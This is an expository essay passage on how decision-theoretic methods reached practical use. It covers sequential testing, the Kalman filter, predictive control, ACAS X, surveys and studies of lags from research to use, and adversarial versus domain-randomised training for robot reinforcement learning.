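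Some of its engineers might also have been trained in statistical quality control. When Wallis and his Stanford colleagues offered to help the government in 1942, W. Edwards Deming, later famous for his work on industrial quality, suggested a short course on the subject for engineers and firms. Wallis thought the resulting programme made a major contribution to the war effort. The Statistical Research Group also wrote a separate work for users, *Sequential analysis of statistical data, applications*.

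The US military, the method's first client, now makes little use of it. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020), written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, found it "underused in recent DoD testing", with two exceptions. Testers who fire projectiles at armour choose each shot based on earlier results, and a military handbook recommends sequential plans for checking how long equipment runs between failures.

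Military testers usually have to set the number of runs, their conditions and their resources early, in a master plan. Scoring one run can take longer than the gap before the next, and the parties may disagree about what happened. The military handbook advises planners to reserve the maximum time a sequential test might take, so that it cannot overrun its budget. Stopping early saves less if the test range has to be kept available until the last possible day anyway.

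Drug trials also need careful planning, yet Wojton and colleagues report that sequential procedures are common there. The US drug regulator publishes guidance on these procedures and lists ethics as one of their advantages, since a trial that stops early exposes fewer patients to the worse treatment. Wojton and colleagues recommend this guidance as a model for the military, but they do not measure how much it contributed to the use of sequential procedures in drug trials. They also judge from the literature, without counting tests, that the military underuses these procedures.

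The neglect may have more to do with test planning in general than with sequential tests. In *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), a National Research Council panel examined plans for testing the Longbow Apache helicopter and several other systems. The panel found no evidence of a methodical approach to planning, and judged the designs below the best industrial practice even though the stakes were very high. A department that plans its tests this way would probably be slow to adopt any improvement in experimental design.

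### The Kalman filter at NASA

Before 1960, engineers who wanted to extract a signal from noisy measurements were, in Cipra's words, "limping along" with a filter that Norbert Wiener had developed during World War II. Rudolf Kalman published his alternative in March 1960 in a journal of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Stanley Schmidt, who headed the Dynamic Analysis Branch at NASA's Ames Research Center, had trouble understanding the paper but thought it could solve the problem of navigating an Apollo spacecraft around the Moon (Song (2016), in *Honoring a legacy algorithm*).

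The filter combines a prediction with a measurement and gives more weight to whichever is more certain. For a single quantity, with prediction x, measurement z, and error variances P and R, the calculation is:

K = P/(P + R)

new estimate = x + K(z − x)

new variance = (1 − K)P

Suppose a navigator predicts that a spacecraft is 1,000 kilometres from a landmark, with a typical error of 3 kilometres, and an instrument with a typical error of 4 kilometres reads 1,010. The variances are 9 and 16, so K = 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36. The new estimate is 1,003.6 kilometres, and its typical error is 2.4 kilometres, smaller than either source's. The computer then uses the laws of motion to carry the estimate forward to the time of the next measurement, increases the variance to allow for what might have happened in between, and repeats the calculation.

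This suited a spacecraft for two reasons. The computer could discard each measurement after using it, because the latest estimate and its variance contain everything the filter needs. The filter could also use readings that didn't fix the position on their own, such as an astronaut's measurement of the angle between a star and the Moon's edge, which gives information about the spacecraft's position in only one direction. *Introduction to the Kalman-Schmidt Filter*, a NASA article, describes this as the filter's advantage over the older method of least squares.

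Kalman's theory covered linear systems, but gravity weakens with the square of distance. Schmidt's group replaced the true equations with straight-line approximations around the current best estimate. If a spacecraft is 1% further from a planet's centre than estimated, gravity is 1.97% weaker than estimated, and the straight line gives 2%. If it is 50% further, gravity is 56% weaker, and the straight line gives 100%. This extended Kalman filter therefore works as long as its estimate is roughly right, but Kalman's proof that his original filter is optimal doesn't apply to it.

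According to SpaceRef's admiring account of Schmidt's career, his team had produced the first practical application by the following summer, and other electrical engineers had rejected Kalman's work. McGee and Schmidt (1985), in *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool for Aerospace*, date the first publicly known application to the early 1960s at Ames. Schmidt was writing about his own achievement, but "publicly known" is a careful qualification, since military engineers could have used the filter earlier without publishing.

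Apollo 11 used an extended Kalman filter in 1969, within ten years of Kalman's paper. Radio stations on the ground also tracked the spacecraft, so the crew did not depend on the filter alone.

NASA then explained the filter to engineers who had not worked on Apollo. Its introduction to the Kalman-Schmidt filter was for technical staff with little background in probability. NASA's *Theory and Application of Kalman Filtering* recommended the technique to designers of communications and control systems, and presented it as an extension of methods they might already know, including least squares and Wiener's filter. By the early 1990s, an engineer quoted by Cipra treated the filter as off-the-shelf technology and said that without it people would have to invent a new algorithm for every application.

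The same filter is half of an LQG controller, but LQG's fragility is less of a danger in navigation. In an LQG loop, an error in the estimate immediately changes the next command, which changes the plant. A spacecraft coasting to the Moon makes only a few course corrections, so its navigators have hours to take more measurements and discover a bad estimate. The main uncertainty also came from random instrument errors, which Kalman's theory assumes and whose size engineers could measure before launch.

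### Refineries write their own control theory

Predictive control was developed in industries that made little use of LQG. In *A Survey of Industrial Model Predictive Control Technology* (2003), Joe Qin and Thomas Badgwell explain that process engineers had to keep temperatures, pressures and valves within limits, and LQG did not account for those limits. Their plants were also nonlinear and hard to model, and many of the engineers had not learned optimal control. Engineers at Shell Oil first applied their own method, dynamic matrix control, in 1973 and presented it at a conference in 1979. Jacques Richalet and colleagues in France independently developed a similar method and described it in 1976.

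The Shell method begins with an experiment on the plant. An engineer opens a valve slightly and records what happens, so the model is a list of numbers and nobody has to write down the chemistry. Suppose that opening a furnace's fuel valve by one unit raises the outlet temperature by 2 degrees after one minute, 5 after two minutes, and 8 from the third minute on. If the controller moves the valve by a now and by b a minute later, the predicted rises are:

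- 2a after one minute
- 5a + 2b after two minutes
- 8a + 5b after three minutes
- 8a + 8b from then on

An operator who wants the outlet 16 degrees hotter could open the valve by 2 units and wait while the outlet becomes 4, then 10, then 16 degrees hotter. A larger first move, partly reversed a minute later, is faster but overshoots. If the temperature must never rise by more than 18 degrees, the largest first move allowed is 2.67 units, followed by −0.67, and the outlet becomes 5.3, 12, 18 and then 16 degrees hotter. The controller searches for the sequence of moves that has the smallest total squared error within such limits. It makes only the first move, then measures the temperature and solves the problem again.

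The method is often profitable because it keeps a process close to a limit. Suppose a product may contain up to 5% of an impurity, and the impurity level has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. An operator who wants a margin of two standard deviations has to aim for 4%. If better control halves the standard deviation, the operator can aim for 4.5% and spend less energy on purification, a saving that a refinery can record in its accounts.

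Early predictive controllers had no general guarantee of stability. An optimal plan for the next half hour can cause a problem after that half hour, and following a succession of such plans can make a plant unstable. Engineers dealt with this by looking further ahead, tuning, and testing. The plants themselves also helped, because most settle down when left alone, and PID loops underneath the controllers kept them steady. Academics proved general stability results mainly from the late 1980s, by adding conditions on where each plan must end.

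In 1963, the Soviet researcher A. I. Propoi proposed controlling a plant by repeatedly re-solving an optimisation problem. The refinery engineers later added a model they could obtain from a simple plant test and a computer program that ran on a real unit.

Specialist software firms sold the method to other companies. Qin and Badgwell counted more than 4,500 applications by 1999, most of them in refining and petrochemicals. These firms supplied the figures, so the total reflects installations rather than controllers still in use. It is still a large number for a method that most early users bought before its theory was complete.

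### A table of costs for avoiding collisions

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if there is a risk of collision. Its designers wrote its rules by hand and refined them over decades, which made the logic hard to modify. In 2008 the US Federal Aviation Administration began funding an alternative, which became ACAS X. Mykel Kochenderfer, Jessica Holland and James Chryssanthacopoulos describe it in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012), written at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

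The designers specify a probabilistic model and a set of penalties, and a computer derives the rules from them. The model's state includes the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until they come close horizontally, and any instruction the pilot has already received. Probabilities describe how the aircraft may move next. A near collision has a very large penalty, and alerts and changes of instruction have smaller ones.

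The computer finds the best action by dynamic programming, which starts at the end of an encounter and works backwards. In an invented example, an approaching aircraft may turn away by itself in the next ten seconds. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 10.

1. If it has not turned away by then, an alert leaves a 2% chance of collision, for an expected cost of 10 + 20 = 30. Staying silent leaves a 50% chance, for a cost of 500. The best action at that point is to alert, at a cost of 30.
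2. An alert now leaves a 0.1% chance of collision, for a cost of 10 + 1 = 11.
3. Waiting costs 30 multiplied by the probability that the other aircraft does not turn away. If that probability is 10%, waiting costs 3 and is better than alerting. If it is 50%, waiting costs 15 and is worse.

The computer does the heavy computation before takeoff, repeating this kind of comparison for a very large number of states and storing the resulting penalties in tables. In flight, the system estimates the current state from its sensors. To allow for sensor errors, it averages the stored penalties over several possible states, then issues the instruction with the lowest average. Wald's inspector faces a similar choice between acting on the evidence so far and waiting for more.

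A minimax designer who disregarded the probabilities would alert immediately, because 11 is less than 30, even if 99 aircraft in 100 turned away. Pilots who receive many needless alerts may stop trusting them, and each unnecessary climb or descent can disturb other traffic. The designers of ACAS X account for the severity of a collision by giving it a cost, which they can set as high as they like, while the probabilities keep the system from reacting to every aircraft that could turn towards its own aircraft.

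In simulated encounters, the optimised logic led to a lower risk of collision than TCAS and alerted less often. These results depend on how well the simulated encounters represent real ones, so the researchers based their models on large collections of radar recordings. They still had to use a lot of judgement in the optimisation. They adjusted the costs repeatedly, because the table with the lowest expected cost under a first set of numbers could still give instructions that pilots and controllers found unacceptable.

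The standards bodies RTCA, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, published a joint standard for the airliner version of ACAS X in 2018. The standard allowed manufacturers to build the system but did not require airlines to replace working units of the older system, TCAS, and most airliners still carry TCAS in 2026.

### Clients, criteria and the size of the change

| Method | What it minimises | Who wanted it | Time |
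|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | Average number of observations, for chosen error rates | US Navy | About two years from question to wartime factories |
| Kalman filter | Average squared error of the estimate | Apollo programme | Little more than a year from paper to first application |
| Predictive control | Squared predicted errors, within limits | The engineers' own employers | In use six years before Shell presented it |
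| ACAS X | Expected cost of collisions and alerts | Federal Aviation Administration | About ten years from first funding to standard |

All four methods had a client with a problem, but this doesn't show that the clients explain their success, because methods that failed may have had clients too. Two failures in Weaver's wartime organisation did. Wiener worked for it on aiming guns, an urgent problem with an eager sponsor, but Weaver did not renew his contract because the work seemed insufficiently practical. Weaver's panel of mathematicians later studied how to use the new B-29 bomber. The leaders of the Army Air Forces cared about the flight tests and eventually supported experiments with models, but Weaver reported that they were "totally (and in most cases emphatically) uninterested" in the broad theory that would tie the results together.

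These cases shared a sponsor, a war and many people with Wald's, so none of those factors can explain the different outcomes. Schuyler had asked for a stopping rule, and Wald gave him one. The Air Forces had not asked for a general theory of air warfare, and no officer had a pending decision that needed one. Having a client therefore seems to matter less than whether that client has asked the question the theory answers. Two failures from one organisation, described largely by its head, are weak evidence, but they are a better comparison than four successes.

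The absence of minimax does not explain why these methods were adopted quickly either. LQG control also minimises an average, yet it disappointed engineers for years, while the Kalman filter inside it succeeded quickly. H-infinity control is for modelling errors whose probabilities engineers usually don't know, whereas in each of the four cases here they could estimate the probabilities or the plant's responses from data they had or could easily collect.

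Certification and the strength of the existing method better explain why ACAS X was the slowest of the four. It had a wealthy client, ample computing power and a theory of dynamic programming dating from the 1950s, but it also had to satisfy international standards committees and compete with a system that already worked. Wald's test only required a factory to change a table of numbers, and Schmidt's filter went into a spacecraft that had no established navigation system to replace.

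## Surveys of engineers and studies of the lag from research to use

The methods described so far are a small and unusual sample, because people mostly remember theories that engineers went on to use. Surveys of specialists cover many more methods. Other researchers have traced finished products back to the research behind them, which also lets them estimate how long research takes to reach use.

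### What 66 control specialists thought

In March 2018 the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) asked its 77 members how much impact various control technologies had had in practice. Sixty-six replied. For each technology they could choose high impact in several industries, high impact in one, medium impact, low impact or none, and they also forecast its future impact. The committee's chair, Samad (2018), in *IFAC Industry Committee*, presented the results to the federation's council. They included these figures:

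| Technology | High impact now | Low or no impact now | High impact in future |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 0% | 78% |
| System identification (building models from measured data) | 65% | 5% | 72% |
| Estimation and filtering | 64% | 11% | 63% |
| Predictive control | 62% | 11% | 85% |
| Robust control | 26% | 35% | 42% |
| Nonlinear control | 21% | 44% | 42% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 38% | 44% |
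| Game theory | 5% | 76% | 17% |

In the survey, robust control (which includes H-infinity design) scored well below predictive control, which began in industry, and below estimation, which includes the Kalman filter. In a newsletter article on the survey, IFAC called robust, nonlinear and adaptive control "crown jewels of control theory" and regretted their low scores.

The labels make some of these figures hard to interpret. Only about three people saw high impact from game theory, but H-infinity design is mathematically a game against the disturbance, and an engineer who uses it would probably credit robust control. A PID controller tuned with H-infinity software still looks like PID control. The question also did not distinguish theories that engineers use during design from components that run in a product. The survey therefore measures the reputation of named methods, which is only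 loosely related to how much engineers use the mathematics.

Opinions of robust control varied with respondents' industry experience. Among those with aerospace experience, 36% saw high impact and 14% saw little or none. In the process industries, which include refining and chemicals, 9% saw high impact and 44% saw little or none. Support for predictive control was similar in aerospace, the process industries and the car industry, ranging from 59% to 64%.

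The committee asked everyone about impact anywhere, so the 36% and the 9% do not measure use in the two industries. A refinery engineer who knew about H-infinity control on satellites, for example, could have answered "high impact in a single sector". Samad and colleagues conclude that many control specialists do not know what happens outside their own field. The answers on predictive control support this conclusion, since about one respondent in nine saw little or no impact from a method whose vendors had counted thousands of installations by 1999.

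The groups were also small. The process industries had 34 respondents, aerospace had 14 and the car industry had ten, and some people belonged to more than one group. The 36% for aerospace represents five people, and it would have been 21% if two of them had answered differently.

The respondents were also not a random sample of engineers. National control organisations and the federation's technical committees had nominated many of them, and 37 of the 77 members worked in universities, against 36 in industry. The large share of academics mattered less than it might have, because many of them had spent years in industry, and in a partial review Samad saw no clear difference between the two groups' answers. A bigger problem is that companies keep some uses of advanced control secret. Secrecy probably hides robust control more than PID control, because a company gains little by concealing a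 method that all its competitors use.

An earlier version of the committee ran a similar survey, which Samad published in 2017. Samad and colleagues describe its results as similar, but this is weak confirmation because members of the earlier committee could stay on in the new one, and some probably answered both surveys. In August 2026, IFAC's web page on the committee's work, *Achievements and Publications*, listed no later survey of impact.

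Repeating the survey would have helped check its forecasts. The newsletter says members were looking five years ahead, to 2023, although the committee's later article mentions ten. Members expected robust control to gain ground and PID control to lose some. In 1982 and 1989, specialists had also wrongly predicted that PID control would decline.

### The committee's explanations

Committee members think researchers and companies judge controllers by different standards. Research papers usually report how fast a controller responds, how well it suppresses disturbances and how much modelling error it tolerates. When committee members asked 79 people in industry what would drive the next generation of products and processes, cost reduction was among the top three answers in seven of eight sectors. It ranked first in aerospace, energy and the process industries, though only five people answered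 for aerospace, compared with 31 for the process industries. A buyer may consider a controller worse if it needs one more sensor, even if it performs better on the researcher's measures, especially since installing a sensor often costs more than the sensor itself.

Existing equipment is another obstacle. Aircraft, power stations and chemical plants run for decades, so a new controller has to work with the sensors, networks, software and displays already there. Companies updating a product also want to reuse its parts.

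A control theorist may also know too little about the industry. Engineers can treat most refinery processes as linear, for example, but in flight control they must deal with nonlinearity directly. A controller may have to respond within milliseconds or minutes, depending on the application. University courses cannot cover such details for every industry, so they tend to use standard laboratory examples such as a pendulum balanced upside down.

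Asking companies to state their problems more clearly may not be enough. One committee member said that industry finds it almost impossible to identify a mathematical problem whose solution would be worth money. Researchers and engineers have to specify a problem together, build a prototype, evaluate it and revise the specification. The Navy's request for a rule to stop testing early, which led to Wald's sequential test, was unusually clear.

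This need for repeated contact is one reason the committee favours moving people from universities into companies. Samad and colleagues think graduates and academics are more willing to join a company's research laboratory than a product division and, once there, can take their expertise to other departments. A university spin-off can also bring expertise to a company. General Motors worked with ODYS, a spin-off from the IMT School in Lucca, Italy, to develop a predictive controller for its turbocharged petrol engines, and put the controller into mass production. Committee members disagreed about the best arrangement. One thought direct partnerships between universities and companies would never work on a large scale, and another preferred independent research institutes as intermediaries.

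Contact between the two groups has declined by some measures. In the 1960s, people from industry held most leadership positions in the IEEE Control Systems Society, one of the field's main professional bodies. They held none from 2011 until at least September 2019, when Samad and colleagues checked. Industry's share of attendance at the federation's own events fell from 19% in 2000–2002 to 14% in 2012–2014. Samad and colleagues report two reasons that emerged from discussions. Companies may see little benefit in supporting professional societies, partly because it seems unlikely to bring a return soon enough to interest them. They also perceive little interest in their participation and little recognition of their contributions.

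Companies were still interested in control itself. Between 1998 and 2017, the annual number of patents that mentioned control systems in the title, abstract or claims grew 7.6-fold, while patents of all kinds grew about 3.2-fold. In the United States, though, control patents grew at roughly the same rate as other patents. An inventor can also mention a control system without using any recent control theory, so the count is weak evidence of whether companies were using what the societies' members published.

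Cost, old equipment and the need for industry knowledge cannot fully explain robust control's low score, because predictive control faced them too. But engineers could install a predictive controller above their existing PID loops, and a refinery could see the savings in its accounts. The developers of predictive control also worked in the industry, so they already had the knowledge that the committee says academics lack.

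### Twenty weapons and their predecessors

Committee members can say which methods they think matter, but not how long research takes to reach a product or what kind of research gets there. Project Hindsight, which the US Department of Defense began in 1965, tried to answer both questions by working backwards from products to research. Its teams of scientists and engineers compared each of 20 recent military systems, including the Minuteman missile, a transport aircraft and a torpedo, with an older system that did roughly the same job. They looked for science and technology that only the newer system used.

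The teams then traced each improvement back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. The teams had about three months for each system and considered only contributions made after the Second World War. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (1969), by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covers 710 events.

In interim results published in 1967, the project's leaders classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, which aims to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem. According to the final report, more than 85% of the technological events occurred after a group working on an application had defined the problem.

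This last figure seems to support the idea that theories spread when a client asks a question first. But the teams started with systems that worked, so they did not learn how often research failed to solve a well-defined problem.

The project made one comparison that accounted for the amount of research. Between 1946 and 1963 the department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion. If every dollar had been equally likely to contribute to a weapon, the other sponsors would have funded nearly 40% of the knowledge used, but they funded only about 5%. Research rarely reached weapons within 20 years unless the military had paid for it, directly or through its contractors. But military sponsors chose research on military problems, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of their money from that of the subjects they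 chose.

About 41% of the research events behind the Lance missile, and 60% of those behind Minuteman II, occurred after development of the system had begun. Lance had gone into development after assurances that the necessary knowledge was already available. According to the report, designers had extrapolated too optimistically from past experience and needed new research when the extrapolation failed. Similarly, LQG control theorists turned seriously to stability margins only after trials on a submarine and an aircraft had gone badly.

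The report does, however, contain evidence that mathematical theory was useful. Four groups of scientific events were important to many of the systems, including the work that led to information and filter theory. The other three concerned inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what problems design engineers faced. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering judged that aiming at a specific application was not enough to predict whether engineers would use a piece of science. It thought the most important factors might be whether the scientist knew which engineers needed the work, and whether those engineers knew who was doing it.

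### Tracing innovations back to the nineteenth century

Project Hindsight alarmed supporters of basic research. Officials at the National Science Foundation, which funds such research, objected to a draft of the first report, and the department rewrote a sentence that had called the contribution of recent undirected science "very small". After publication, Physics Today's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* reported that federal officials doubted whether the results showed much about basic research as a whole, and were considering a similar study of basic research.

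The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) reached the opposite conclusion. It covered five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a technique in which chemists trap reactive molecules in a frozen gas. The researchers set no limit on how far back they looked, and some of the events they identified date from the 1850s. They classified about 70% of the events as "non-mission" research, done without special regard to its application, and found such research at the origin of all five innovations.

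Ferrites show how long the chains could be. The researchers traced their history from crystal chemistry in 1895 through work on telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism. The number of events peaked in the 1930s, and computer makers began using ferrites for memory in the early 1950s. Someone who looked back only 20 years from then would have missed about the first 35 years of this work.

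The TRACES data can be used to estimate how much the choice of period mattered. Twenty years before an innovation, 70% of its non-mission events had already happened, but only 38% of its mission-oriented events (research for a specific application). If 70 of 100 events were non-mission, a study limited to the last 20 years would find 21 of them. It would also find between 19 and all 30 of the others, if development work came at least as late as mission-oriented research. The non-mission share would therefore fall from 70% to between 41% and 53%.

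Despite this large drop, the share is still far above Hindsight's 0.3%. Even a ten-year limit would leave it at 26% or more. The shorter period therefore explains only part of the disagreement, although Hindsight's critics focused on it.

Hindsight's comparisons with older systems probably mattered a great deal too. If a new missile and its predecessor both relied on Newtonian mechanics, the teams did not count it as an improvement. TRACES studied mostly new kinds of products, for which older science would count. The definitions also differed, and each TRACES team had considerable freedom in classifying its own events. Both sponsors had an interest in the answer, since the Defense Department wanted to know whether its research money was producing better weapons and the Foundation needed a case for funding non-mission research.

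The two results are compatible if Hindsight describes how engineers improve a familiar kind of product and TRACES describes where new kinds of product come from. Hindsight's leaders said their results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over periods of 50 years or more.

The Hindsight and TRACES methods would give different histories of H-infinity control. A Hindsight team that studied the research Harrier's 1993 controller and looked back 20 years would find George Zames's 1981 paper and the 1989 formulas, which both addressed a known weakness in control design. It would miss the small-gain theorem, which Zames published in 1966, and would not count the older mathematics that the new controller shared with the one it replaced. A TRACES team would include all of this and might conclude that the method had begun as pure theory.

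### Average lags from seven years to thirty

The final Hindsight report estimates that directed basic research took about nine years to appear in a military system, and that some undirected research took 20 years or more. The teams ignored work from before the end of World War II and finished collecting data in 1967, so they could not have observed a lag much longer than 20 years.

Economists' later estimates of the average lag differ by a factor of four, largely because they measured different things. Edwin Mansfield (1991), in *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation*, asked 76 large American firms about new products and processes that they could not have developed without recent academic research, or could have developed only after a substantial delay. These made up about 11% of the firms' new products and 9% of their new processes. On average, about seven years passed between the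 academic research and the first commercial use. Mansfield counted research as recent only if it was less than 15 years old, so this average leaves out the slowest cases.

James Adams (1990), in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, compared the number of scientific papers in each field with the later productivity of American manufacturing industries that employed scientists from that field. He estimated a lag of about 20 years, or about 30 when the knowledge came through other industries. Mansfield's lag ends with the first sale, but Adams's includes the time an innovation takes to spread, because an industry becomes more productive only after many firms have adopted it. Adams inferred the connection from trends rather than tracing particular discoveries to particular factories.

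The lag for a single theory also depends on when the count begins. H-infinity control took about four years to reach the Harrier counting from the 1989 formulas, 14 years from Zames's first presentation in 1979, and 27 years from the small-gain theorem. An average over many theories hides dozens of such choices. Comparing one theory's lag with a published average is therefore risky, as is calling a theory late because it has taken more than seven years.

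### Citations from patents to mathematics

With citation data, researchers can trace far more work than historians could by hand. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles. An article that a patent cites directly has a distance of 1. An article that no patent cites, but that a distance-1 article does, has a distance of 2, and so on along the shortest chain of citations.

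Of the articles cited at least once, 80% connected to a later patent through a chain of citations, and 61% of patents connected to an earlier article. Most of the connected articles and patents were two to four steps from the other group. Mathematics was among the fields farthest from patents, while much of computer science was close to them. This fits the history of H-infinity control, in which theorists spent years turning an abstract problem into formulas that others then turned into software.

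But a chain of citations is much weaker evidence of influence than a traced history. Researchers cite papers for many reasons, including courtesy and disagreement. If ten later papers cite each paper, with no overlap, four steps lead to 10,000 papers. Some of these are likely to be close to a patent even if the original theorem helped no one invent anything. A distance of four or five steps therefore shows only that a theorem might have contributed.

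Many uses of research also never appear in patents. The wartime factories that adopted Wald's sequential test and the engineers who repaired Rosetta's controller had no obvious reason to file a patent. A company that wants to keep its control method secret won't patent it, because patents are public.

Engineers rarely cite ideas that have become part of their education. Hindsight's report suggests that undirected science contributes to engineering mainly through what engineers learn as undergraduates, such as Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, and through handbooks that present research results conveniently. Its teams could not count these contributions as events. The same difficulty affects attempts to measure Wald's influence on statistics. Users of wavelet software, which minimax helped to shape, have no reason to cite him. Neither do users of standard significance tests, which are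 older than his theory, so a count of citations would not show which of the two his work influenced.

### Theories that nobody used

A more serious gap is that these studies leave out theories that never reached practice. Hindsight and TRACES began with finished products, and Mansfield began with innovations that firms had already introduced. For example, if 100 theories are published in the same year, engineers might adopt 20 after five years, 20 after 15 years and 20 after 40 years, and never use the other 40. A researcher who looks only at products from the first 20 years would find 40 successes and an average lag of ten years. The average for all 60 theories that engineers eventually use is 20 years, and no average can include the 40 that they never use.

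The researcher could avoid the problem by starting with all 100 theories and reporting what share had reached practice by each date: 20% after five years, 40% after 15 and 60% after 40. Unlike an average lag of ten or 20 years, these figures would also let someone estimate the chance that a theory still unused will eventually be used. After 15 years, 60 of the 100 theories are unused and 20 of those will eventually reach practice, so the chance is one in three. After 40 years it is zero.

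Ahmadpoor and Jones came closest to such a study, because they started with a very large body of articles and looked forward as well as back. But they left out articles that nobody had cited, and a connection to a patent can exist without any use. The IFAC survey did include unsuccessful methods. For example, 74% of respondents thought that repetitive control, a technique for tasks that repeat in a regular cycle, had had little or no impact. But the survey covered only families of methods that were well enough known to have a name.

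## Experiments comparing worst-case training with simpler methods

Machine-learning researchers can isolate the effect of a method much better than historians, who cannot hold the task, budget and engineers constant while varying only the method. Researchers can train a worst-case method and a simpler one on the same simulated task, then test both under the same changed conditions. They have made such comparisons for robot control, classification and, to a lesser extent, the choice of training data.

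### From H-infinity control to a trained adversary

In reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), researchers call the decision rule a policy and score it by rewards instead of losses. They often train robot policies in a simulator, which never matches the robot exactly, so they face the same model uncertainty as control engineers.

Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, carried H-infinity control over to this setting. They presented the work in 2000 and published a journal version in 2005. A modelling error has the same effect on a robot as an extra disturbance, and because the error depends on the robot's own motion, it does not behave like random noise. They therefore trained a second program, the disturber, alongside the controller, and scored both by

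r + γ²w²

where r is the ordinary reward and w is the disturbance. The controller learns actions that raise the total, and the disturber learns the w that lowers it most. A push of size w adds γ²w² to the total, so it helps the disturber only if it reduces r by more than that. If γ is too small, pushing is so cheap that no suitable policy exists, just as no H-infinity controller exists when the target is too low.

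For a pendulum near its upright position, where the equations are almost linear, the learned controller matched the one from the H-infinity formulas. A harder task was to swing a hanging pendulum up to vertical. After training with a 1-kilogram pendulum, the robust controller could also swing up one with three times the weight and 30 times the friction, which an ordinary reinforcement-learning controller could not. On the original pendulum, the ordinary controller needed fewer swings. Because the comparison covers only one altered pendulum, it shows that the method can help but not how often it does.

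Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to larger neural networks. Their method, RARL, adds an adversary that applies forces to chosen points on a simulated robot, such as its feet. Training alternates between the robot's policy and the adversary, keeping one fixed while the other learns. The researchers trained 50 policies on each of five tasks and compared them with policies trained by the same algorithm without an adversary. In undisturbed tests, the best RARL policy outscored the best ordinary policy by 5,854 to 5,418 on a two-legged walker and by 5,444 to 5,093 on a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah. It tied or did slightly worse on the other three tasks. RARL policies also generally kept more of their reward when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction.

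RARL and the baseline method ran for the same number of iterations, but each RARL iteration also included simulated runs to train the adversary. Pinto and colleagues did not compare RARL with training a policy on varied masses and frictions, which is a larger gap in the evidence.

### Training on many simulators at once

Domain randomisation is that missing alternative. At the start of each simulated run, the computer draws the robot's mass, friction, motor delays and other properties from ranges an engineer has set. Training raises the average reward over these draws. In decision-theoretic terms, this minimises expected loss under a rough, invented prior.

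Suppose policy A scores 100 in nine simulators and 20 in the tenth, while policy B scores 80 in all ten. Domain randomisation favours A, whose mean score is 92 to B's 80, and a worst-case criterion favours B, whose lowest score is 80 to A's 20. Some methods compromise by averaging over only each policy's worst simulators. B wins by 80 to 60 over the worst fifth, but A wins by 84 to 80 over the worst half. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, treat adversarial training as domain randomisation that optimises this lower tail instead of the mean. They think its conservatism helps when the real conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, and needlessly lowers performance otherwise.

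Current robots are mostly trained for average performance across varied simulations rather than for the worst case. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call domain randomisation, which takes this average approach, one of the most popular methods and credit it with milestones in dexterous manipulation, four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing. Their entry on adversarial training describes only robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) and lists no such milestones.

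Recent humanoid projects fit this pattern. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes training with random pushes, delays, masses and friction. *HuMBLE* (2026) reports using domain randomisation on the Atlas R1 and Unitree G1 robots, and *PDM* (2026) reports using it on the PM01. These are published research projects, and companies may train their products differently.

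The extra work of training against an adversary probably explains part of this preference. In the PM01 project, one graphics card simulated 8,192 robots in parallel and finished training in about 20 hours. Giving each simulated robot a different mass adds very little work. Using an adversary means training a second network and deciding how strong it may be. Pinto and colleagues warned that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task.

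### Adversaries and random simulators in the same tests

The first careful comparison dates from 2020. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, gave every method the same number of simulated steps and repeated the training from ten random starts. They then tested the policies on eight combinations of friction that none had met in training. The average rewards were:

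| Training | Hopper (one leg) | Half-cheetah (two legs) | Ant (four legs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

A single adversary helped much less than several. Vinitsky and colleagues explain this with the example of a robot that must walk east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops. If each run uses an adversary chosen at random from several, the robot has to prepare for wind from both directions. Wald's theory also allows Nature to randomise, so a single predictable adversary is a poor substitute for Nature.

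Domain randomisation performed best on two robots but badly on the half-cheetah, where the researchers had drawn friction from 0.1 to 0.9 times its normal value. The policy specialised in slippery floors, which raised its reward on them but lowered its average over the whole range. When the researchers changed the range to 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation gave the most robust policy.

Some of the early failures came from poor searches for the worst case, not from the worst-case criterion itself. In *RRLS* (2024), a set of standard tests, domain randomisation had better worst-case results than RARL on all but three tasks, and RARL had worse average results than ordinary training on most tasks. But M2TD3, a minimax method introduced in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022), had better worst-case and average results than ordinary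 training.

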